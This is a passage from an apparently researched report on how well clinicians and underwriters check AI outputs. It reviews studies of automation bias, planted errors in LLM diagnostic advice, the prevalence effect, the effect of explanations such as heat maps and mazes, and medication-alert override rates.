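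Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones but did not test radiologists without suggestions, so the radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway. A smaller experiment by Taib and colleagues included that test. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie. So readers missed more cancers partly because they searched less, not only because they deferred to the system after looking.

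These researchers included far more AI errors than a working system would make, and screening trials with real systems have found more cancers than screening without AI, so neither result means that AI makes mammography worse overall.

### Advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch errors in a language model's advice. The study took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's real recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the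 six cases.

Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with clean advice averaged 85% and the group with planted errors averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case and were free not to use the model, so neither time pressure nor compulsion seems enough to explain the loss. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

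Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source misleads people. The trial didn't test this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Sánchez describes a study by Gaube and colleagues that gives the objection some support. Physicians received identical wrong advice labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent.

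If they are right, "automation bias" is a poor name for what happened. The distinction matters little to whether human review works as a safeguard, because the reviewer still missed the error, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. Warning doctors specifically about machines would then miss the cause, while making advice easier to check would help whether it came from a person or a machine. A faulty system can also mislead more people than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice throughout a hospital.

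The same team, Qazi and colleagues, later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

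The traffic light is more than a reminder to think, because it shows a physician which cases deserve suspicion, so other software does part of the checking. That could save reviewers a lot of time if the rating models make different mistakes from the model they rate. But the researchers planted the errors, and another model may spot a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If the models shared a mistake, the light would be green and could discourage the reviewer from looking, as Romanchuk and Bondar fear passed tests do. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed.

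### Measuring the checking itself

All these scores measure whether people got the answer right, but only the eye-tracking study recorded how they checked. A participant who never looked at the evidence gets the same score as one who looked and misjudged it. More time or easier access to the evidence might help the first participant, but not necessarily the second.

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed earlier automation experiments to find out why automation bias appears in some tasks and not in others. Some single tasks produced it, although most researchers had thought it required several tasks at once, as in a cockpit. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the bias depends on verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to establish whether the automation is working correctly. The demands of simultaneous tasks add up, which would explain why busy people are prone to the bias. Liu, Han and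 colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, summarise the proposal as a prediction that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. If so, opacity should increase deference as well as the effort of checking.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's scenario included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the system gave a correct alert about it. In another third, the system gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. The remaining scenarios had no alerts. The researchers told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference, which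 they could open from the alert.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Telling students to check did not make them check enough. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts misled them, even though the reference that would have disproved the alerts was one click away. The missed medicines also complicate the objection that any wrong information misleads people. The system gave no alert about the dangerous medicine, and a missing alert misleads only someone who relies on the system for alerts.

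The alerts could still be worth having. Using the figures in the table, alerts that caught a share q of dangerous prescriptions would lead to fewer misses than no alerts if

$$8.3q + 77.8(1-q) < 49.1$$

which holds when q is above about 41%. A fairly poor system would pass that test, although the calculation ignores the safe medicines that patients would go without. It also assumes that students would trust a poor system as much as a good one.

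Neither lengthening the scenarios nor interrupting students with an extra task changed the results appreciably, so the experiment didn't support the idea that complexity matters. The long scenarios contained 17 pieces of information and eight medicines, compared with six and three in the short ones. But they don't seem to have been harder. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 46% of the short scenarios and 48% of the long ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about outputs that are really difficult to verify, such as an opaque risk score that can't be checked against a reference.

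In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) measured checking directly by recording how participants used the drug reference. Participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing the reference when decision support was switched on. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, published by a US government health agency, notes that students were less likely to consult the reference even when the decision support was wrong. In those cases, Lyell and colleagues report, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

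This is better evidence about verification than a final score because it shows what people did before they decided. Outside medicine, *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on AI that pre-selects job applicants, similarly found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. The task resembles underwriting because both involve judging a stranger from a file.

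Reviewers can open the evidence without using it. The 2017 paper cites studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing everything they needed to refute it. Researchers call this looking but not seeing. A hospital or lender that logs which documents reviewers open can therefore detect skipped checks, but it can't conclude that the other checks were sound.

### When errors are rare

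Most of these experiments made errors common so that researchers would have enough to count. Errors should be much rarer in ordinary use, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

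Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. People who have learned that "nothing there" is nearly always right give that answer more readily, which is usually sensible but leads to missed cancers in screening.

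A wrong output from an accurate system is a rare target in the same sense. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) similarly reports that people using decision support are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Bastani and Cachon's argument about pay concerned reviewers who decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The prevalence effect is a separate problem because it can affect reviewers who are trying to catch errors.

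Suppose a lender's system improves so that its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and as a result its underwriters catch only 60% of the errors instead of 80%. In every 1,000 files, they used to catch 40 errors and miss 10, and now they catch six and miss four. Applicants are better off, but at 20 minutes a file, each caught error now takes about 56 hours of checking instead of about eight. Most of that increase comes from errors being rarer. Even if the underwriters still caught 80% of them, each caught error would take about 42 hours.

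Yin and colleagues' planted errors might help with this as well as with motivation, because reviewers would see more errors. But the evidence on prevalence comes mainly from studies of people searching images, so the effect may not be equally strong for an underwriter comparing a payslip with a form.

### Combining a prediction with one's own evidence

People can also misuse a system by ignoring it when it is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their assessments, but seeing the predictions did not improve them on average.

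The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times L_{\text{own}} \times L_{\text{AI}}$$

The first L is how strongly the radiologist's own reading points to the disease, and the second is how much the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. Radiologists departed from the rule by giving the prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and by treating it as independent evidence when it partly repeated what they had already seen.

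Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the initial odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 6, which brings the probability to 40%. The AI also predicts pneumonia. If its prediction rests on something she hadn't noticed, it multiplies the odds by another 6, and the probability rises to 80%. If the AI responded to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the probability stays at 40%. A radiologist who can't tell these cases apart, and who gives the prediction half its weight in both (a factor of about 2.4), ends up at about 62% when the correct probability is either 80% or 40%.

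Opacity can spoil a judgement even when the reviewer is skilled and the prediction is good. To give the prediction the right weight, she needs to know how much its evidence overlaps with her own. An underwriter faces the same difficulty when an applicant has missed payments and a low score. If the missed payments caused the low score, she shouldn't count them twice.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Results from the later experiment on true and false statements also supported dividing cases between humans and AI.

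Physicians also failed to benefit from good advice in Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. As Sánchez reports, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why this advantage disappeared when physicians used the model. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the terms of *Queue & AI*, the time for a check approaches the time for the whole task. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why doctors follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, since they can't easily tell the two apart.

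### Differences between the laboratory and the ward

Experimenters have to make errors frequent, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Systems in actual use make fewer errors than the 30% in Dratsch's test set or the three cases in six in Qazi's trials, so total harm should be smaller. But reviewers in practice could also be less likely to catch any given error than reviewers in the experiments, because people miss rare targets more often (the prevalence effect) and because a long run of good outputs gives them more reason to trust the next one.

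Time pressure probably makes reviewers miss more errors in practice than in these experiments. Schlicker's participants could replay each recording without limit, and Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes a case. A busy emergency physician can't give every alert that long. Real consequences may make reviewers catch more errors, since a missed cancer in a reader study harms nobody, and some participants would surely take more care if a real patient or their own legal liability were at stake. But the radiologists in the hospital part of Evans's study were doing their ordinary work and still missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

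The largest omission from these experiments is the patient. A written case contains only what its author included, so a participant who doubts the advice can do little except reconsider the same information. A doctor on a ward can ask another question, repeat an examination, order a test or wait a few hours and look again. An underwriter can phone the employer. These checks bring in new facts without requiring access to the model, so they are often the best way to deal with its opacity. The experiments mostly rule out such checks, so they measure how well people judge an output from a fixed set of evidence.

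A trial in real clinics found less sign of copying than the laboratory results might suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some physicians saw patients with the help of a chatbot's assessment and others without it. The researchers could not reliably tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But they planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how many wrong assessments these physicians would have caught. The notes could also be similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, or because the physicians hardly read its assessments.

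## Experiments on whether explanations make checking cheaper

If reviewers often miss wrong outputs, explaining each output is an obvious remedy. An explanation saves work if it helps reviewers find errors faster or find ones they would have missed. But it could also just raise their confidence in every output, including the wrong ones. Distinguishing these effects requires experiments that include wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. Participants could raise their scores by agreeing more often, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that anyone checked the advice.

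### What each kind of explanation lets a reviewer check

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it raised or lowered the output. In a simple additive credit score, this is the input's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose each missed payment lowers the score by 30 points, and the average applicant has missed one payment. If an applicant has missed four, her missed payments get an attribution of minus 90 points. An underwriter can confirm the four missed payments in her credit file, but can't tell from the file whether 30 points is the right penalty.

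Attributions are harder to read when inputs interact. Suppose a score falls by 100 points only if an applicant has both high debts and a new job. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would assign 50 points of the loss to each if the baseline is an applicant with neither. An underwriter could easily conclude that clearing the debts would restore 50 points, when it would restore all 100.

A counterfactual reason avoids this misreading because it gives a change that would have altered the decision, such as "with debts below £5,000, this application would have passed". A refusal can have several counterfactuals (a longer time in the job would also have worked), and a lender may give only one of them. For images, a counterfactual is an altered version of the scan that the model would have diagnosed differently.

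A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A cited source record links a statement to the evidence for it. For example, an AI scribe might link each sentence of a clinical note to the moment in the recording when the patient said it.

| Explanation | What the reviewer can confirm | What she still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The named inputs are correct | Whether the model weights them sensibly |
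| Counterfactual reason | The deciding fact is correct | Whether that fact should decide the case |
| Heat map | The coloured region contains something abnormal | What the model took it to mean |
| Cited source record | The source supports the statement | Whether the output left something out |

### Effort and the maze experiments

People who accept wrong advice may be making a choice about effort, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They apply to explanations the same trade-off between effort and benefit as in Bastani and Cachon's argument about pay. If the system is wrong with probability p, a right answer is worth B to the reviewer, and a check that always finds the error costs her effort c, she should check when

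$$c < pB$$

An explanation makes checking easier only if following it takes less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't meet this condition. In one experiment, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Judging those figures is about as hard as guessing the total.

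The researchers used mazes to vary the effort. They recruited 731 people online for five experiments and asked them which of four exits led out of each maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right for 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The main measure was overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

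In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the smallest, which were easy anyway. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too but didn't find a benefit, so a task may have to be quite hard before an explanation changes what people do.

In the second experiment, another 170 people received the same kind of route as a list of words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the route drawn. The researchers found no difference between the written route and no explanation. This experiment is the most useful for judging opacity because both formats disclosed every step of the AI's stated route, but only the drawing made those steps easy to check.

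A smaller experiment made the mistakes even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group had only 15 people, though, and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory.

They also varied the benefit of checking. In the fourth experiment, 114 people received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they relied on wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. By the rule above, someone who expects one suggestion in five to be wrong gains at most 0.2 cents by checking when the bonus is 1 cent, and at most 10 cents when it is 50. At the other experiments' basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, it takes about half a second to earn the first sum and half a minute to earn the second. In the last experiment, 76 people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy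 to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

Together these results are good evidence that the effort of checking affects how often people do it. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can recognise a wall and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The reasons given for a wrong credit score may all look sensible.

### Explaining the model or supporting the answer

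Fok and Weld (2023) generalise from the mazes in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the certificate for a hard problem in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking one is quick. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. If a model calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the answer. If a model answers a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps.

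Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments and ask whether a person with an explained AI did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five comparisons, and in all five the combination did better than both. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the remaining three it did, but not because of the explanation, since it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The 24 include an experiment on lending and one on sepsis treatment, both with feature attributions as explanations.

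Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results, which may be why the split is so neat. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, none of them medical or financial. Their list is a good reason to expect little from feature attributions, but it doesn't show that a verifiable explanation of a diagnosis or a credit score would succeed.

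Credit decisions are also hard to check because a score is a forecast. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical files and identical predictions, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation could have helped the underwriter tell them apart. They suggest judging a reviewer by whether deferring to the system was the better strategy given what she knew, not by how the loan turned out. An underwriter can still verify the facts behind a score, and an explanation that points to a disputed debt could save her from searching the whole file.

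Many explanations allow only a partial check of an AI's output. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, its reason is bad, but there may be another route to the exit. Similarly, an underwriter who finds that the debt behind a refusal belongs to someone else has disproved the reason, but the applicant may still be a poor risk. A clinician can confirm each sentence of a clinical note against its cited source but can't find an omitted treatment this way. The guidance collected by Atiku warns about such omissions, among other errors.

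Fok and Weld also consider a maze in which all three exits are reachable and the task is to find the nearest. They predict that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, while drawing the shortest routes to all three would. They have not tested this. Diagnosis often has the same structure. A physician can't tell from the evidence for pneumonia how strong the evidence for heart failure is, so if an explanation covers only the suggested diagnosis, she has to work out the alternatives herself.

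### Heat maps and biased models

Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation could also help by exposing a serious flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer but its heat map highlights something outside the lung, the radiologist has a reason to distrust it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a very similar situation. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of them also saw heat maps.

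*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted signs such as low bone density, which indicates a patient's age but not whether the lungs are infected.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

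| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost because of the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly too strong, since the interval includes recovering more than half of the loss. But even a 7.2-point improvement would leave a loss of about four points, so heat maps of this kind would be a weak safeguard.

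The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share b of predictions were biased like these, predictions without heat maps would help on balance only if

$$2.9(1-b) > 11.3b$$

which holds when b is below about 20%. With heat maps the limit rises to about 33%. That would be a worthwhile gain if it were real, but it rests on differences of 1.5 and 2.3 points between the two groups, which could be due to chance.

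Many clinicians accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia even when the map highlighted bone. The map showed which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not what information the model had drawn from it. To use the map, a clinician had to notice that the region was irrelevant, guess that the model was responding to age, and conclude that the prediction was unsound. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many had little reason to look for such a pattern. The researchers suggest that text might work better than images. A line such as "based mainly on the patient's age" would take a few seconds to read, and any clinician knows that age alone doesn't establish pneumonia.

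Other studies of heat maps have had similar results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, they counted 23 as positive, but some of the benefit came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one study they counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing them changed for the worse.

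Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment that fell outside their review's criteria because people had designed its explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. An eye-tracking study, also outside the review, found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

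Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that give clinicians something to compare, such as similar past cases, counterfactual images, or arguments for and against a diagnosis. That fits Fok and Weld's prediction about showing all the routes, but the evidence is thin. The largest of these studies, with 118 participants, found that counterfactual images beat heat maps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not experts, and satisfaction doesn't show that anyone caught more errors. The two studies that reported less automation bias had 10 and 16 readers, and accuracy in the one with 16 rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

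### A language model's reasoning

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, so the reader doesn't have to interpret a coloured patch. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether such explanations help physicians. At a hospital in Chengdu, 28 physicians each diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each case three times, first from the admission record, then after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning and analysis.

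The list of candidates improved the physicians' diagnoses, mainly those of the less experienced. Reading the reasoning didn't significantly improve them further. When the correct disease was missing from the list, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, physicians were far more likely to stay at the same level or get worse. The odds ratio was 46 after they saw the list and 54 after they saw the reasoning, so the reasoning didn't remove the effect. Both estimates are very imprecise, with confidence intervals from about 6 or 7 up to several thousand.

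These ratios also overstate how badly the model misled people, because Yu and colleagues counted unchanged answers together with worse ones. A list without the right disease can hardly help a physician who hasn't thought of it, so even a physician who sensibly ignored the list would be expected to show no improvement. The physicians rated the model's information as less useful when the list was wrong, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the problem at the time.

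The study suggests that reading the reasoning isn't an easy way to check this kind of diagnosis. A physician who doesn't recognise a rare disease may be convinced by a fluent argument for the wrong one, because she lacks the knowledge to judge it. The order of the steps may matter too, since everyone saw the reasoning after answering twice, and some might have used it better if they had seen it before committing to an answer.

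### How the layout changes review time

The experiments described so far mostly measured accuracy or overreliance. The effort of checking also depends on how long it takes, which Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. With help from a conversational AI, 22 general practitioners in China each diagnosed 40 patients, distinguishing between lung diseases such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. The researchers presented the AI's explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and varied how often its suggestions were wrong.

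| Format | Correct | Average time | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but physicians chose from only three diagnoses and nearly always picked the right one, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Physicians were faster with tables. They would get through about 41 cases an hour, compared with 34 with flowcharts, which would matter to any department short of reviewers.

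Physicians' trust in a format did not match how quickly or accurately they worked with it. They trusted highlighted text most and tables least, though they were about equally accurate with both. Eight of the 22 physicians preferred highlighted text, more than chose any other format, partly because it was familiar. A hospital would therefore learn little about how well clinicians can check with a format by asking which one they like.

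The ranking of the formats also changed with the AI's reliability. Decision trees were the fastest format with the more reliable system, at 79 seconds, but took 107 seconds with the less reliable one, compared with 91 for tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that physicians did more checking when the suggestions were worse, which seems plausible. If so, a hospital that times its reviewers only while the system is working well will underestimate how much time they need when it deteriorates. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four formats saved time overall.

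### When reviewers can see the whole model

An explanation of one output usually summarizes a model that the reviewer can't see. An alternative is to show her the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula's weights, while others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference between them came from seeing how the model worked.

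People who saw the two-feature formula understood it better, since they could predict its output more accurately. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw only its output. For example, the two-feature formula priced one $649,000 apartment at $1.19 million, and the eight-feature formula overpriced it by about $450,000.

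The researchers attribute this to information overload. Someone following the arithmetic may not consider that the apartment is odd and that the formula wasn't made for it. A scorecard could distract an underwriter in the same way, since every sum on it can be correct even when the score handles the applicant's circumstances badly. In such cases, a plain warning that the case is unusual might help more than showing the weights. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, gives this kind of warning when it returns "indeterminate".

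### Explanations that are themselves wrong

So far the explanations have mostly described accurately what the system did. But attribution methods for complex models are approximations, and an explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it gives reasons other than those that produced the output. The reviewer then has to verify the explanation as well as the output.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, and the argument can still be worth checking. Fok and Weld are right when the reviewer can check the answer itself. If software reports a fracture and marks a spot on the X-ray, the radiologist can look for a fracture there, whatever made the model report one. Their claim doesn't hold for a credit refusal, because the underwriter can't check the forecast directly.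 She can only check the information behind it, and with an unfaithful explanation she would check the wrong information. A lender may also have a legal duty to give the applicant the real reasons.

A direct test of an explanation is to change the input it names and see whether the score moves as it should. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. They found that some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a model's refusals, but performance varied and no tool was best for every purpose. A lender therefore has to test the tool on its own model and can't assume an explanation is faithful just because it comes from a well-known method.

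An imperfect explanation can still save a lot of checking time. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applications, five of them because of a false entry in the credit file. Underwriters who spend 20 minutes reading each file in full, and catch 80% of errors, find four of the five in about 33 hours. If they instead check only the entry that the explanation names, which takes three minutes, and always recognise a false one, they finish in five hours. They find 5f of the errors, where f is the share of the five cases in which the explanation names the false entry, so they match the full check when f is 80%. A lender that hasn't measured f can't tell whether its underwriters are finding as many errors in less time or missing more of them because they check the wrong entries.

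In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should avoid this problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. She points out that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

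Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the columns in the data have a clear meaning, and credit is one of her best examples. In 2018 the scoring company FICO published about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and invited competitors to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that combined a small number of subscores for things like missed payments, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best opaque models they had tried. One dataset can't settle the question for every lender, especially lenders that use far more inputs. But the result does mean that a lender with an opaque score should have to show how much more accurate it is than a readable one.

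A readable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but in the apartment experiment, people who could read the pricing formula caught fewer of its large mistakes than people who could not. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which whether people had a readable model or an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque one made no significant difference to their decisions. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for the people who build and test a model, who have time to look for a weight that makes no sense, than for an underwriter with 14 minutes per file.

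Rudin's argument is also weaker for medical images. A credit file contains meaningful quantities that a points table can add up, but the individual pixels of an X-ray mean nothing, and no points table for them comes close to a neural network's accuracy. Rudin proposes building networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so that a reader can see which past case a region resembles. The reader learns more from this than from a heat map but still has to judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. In the one test of such explanations on Fok and Weld's list, which involved image classification, people using them did not outperform both unaided people and the AI. A hospital may therefore get more assurance from validating an image-reading network on many patients than from explaining its output for each one.

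## Time and workload measured in hospitals and clinics

Hospitals have records of real reviewers at work, which most of the experiments lacked, but hospitals rarely know which outputs were wrong. Medication alerts are an example. When a doctor orders a medicine, the prescribing software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list.

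### Medication alerts

The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that doctors override. Hospitals can compute it from their logs in minutes, but the result depends on what they count. If one order sets off three alerts (an interaction, a duplicate and a high dose) and the doctor proceeds, the log records three overrides for a single decision. The log may also record an override when a doctor keeps the order but arranges a blood test because of the alert.

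A high rate could mean that the alerts are poor, that doctors are too hurried to read them, or both. Let a be the share of alerts that deserve a change to the order, m the share of those that doctors wrongly override, and f the share of needless alerts that doctors wrongly obey. Then

$$\text{override rate} = a\,m + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Very different hospitals can have the same rate. The three invented hospitals below each show 1,000 alerts, and doctors override 900 of them.

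| Hospital | Alerts that deserved action | Of these, overridden | Needless alerts obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Doctors at hospital A handle every alert correctly and would lose nothing if the software stopped showing the other 900. Doctors at hospital B ignore two-thirds of the warnings they need. Hospital C has poor alerts, and its doctors can't tell the good ones from the bad.

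To find out which of these it resembles, a hospital needs a pharmacist or physician to read the patient records for a sample of overrides and judge whether continuing each order was reasonable. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 300 overrides would take 50 hours. The sample should also include alerts that doctors followed. In Lyell and Magrabi's prescribing experiment, false alerts often led students to withhold safe medicines, and each of those mistakes would have lowered the override rate. A hospital could therefore meet a target for a low override rate by getting doctors to follow false alerts.

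Poor alerts can also make doctors hurry. If a proper check takes one minute and one alert in ten deserves action, a doctor spends ten minutes checking for each useful alert. If one in three deserves action, she spends three minutes. A doctor who has learned that few alerts deserve action may start overriding them unread, even when she has time to check. Removing needless alerts could therefore both save time and make doctors less likely to miss the useful ones.

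### Workload by type of tool

To measure how demanding the work is, which override rates don't show, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. Gong and colleagues collected 21 studies that used the index or another validated questionnaire on workload or burnout, covering 2,885 health professionals in seven countries.

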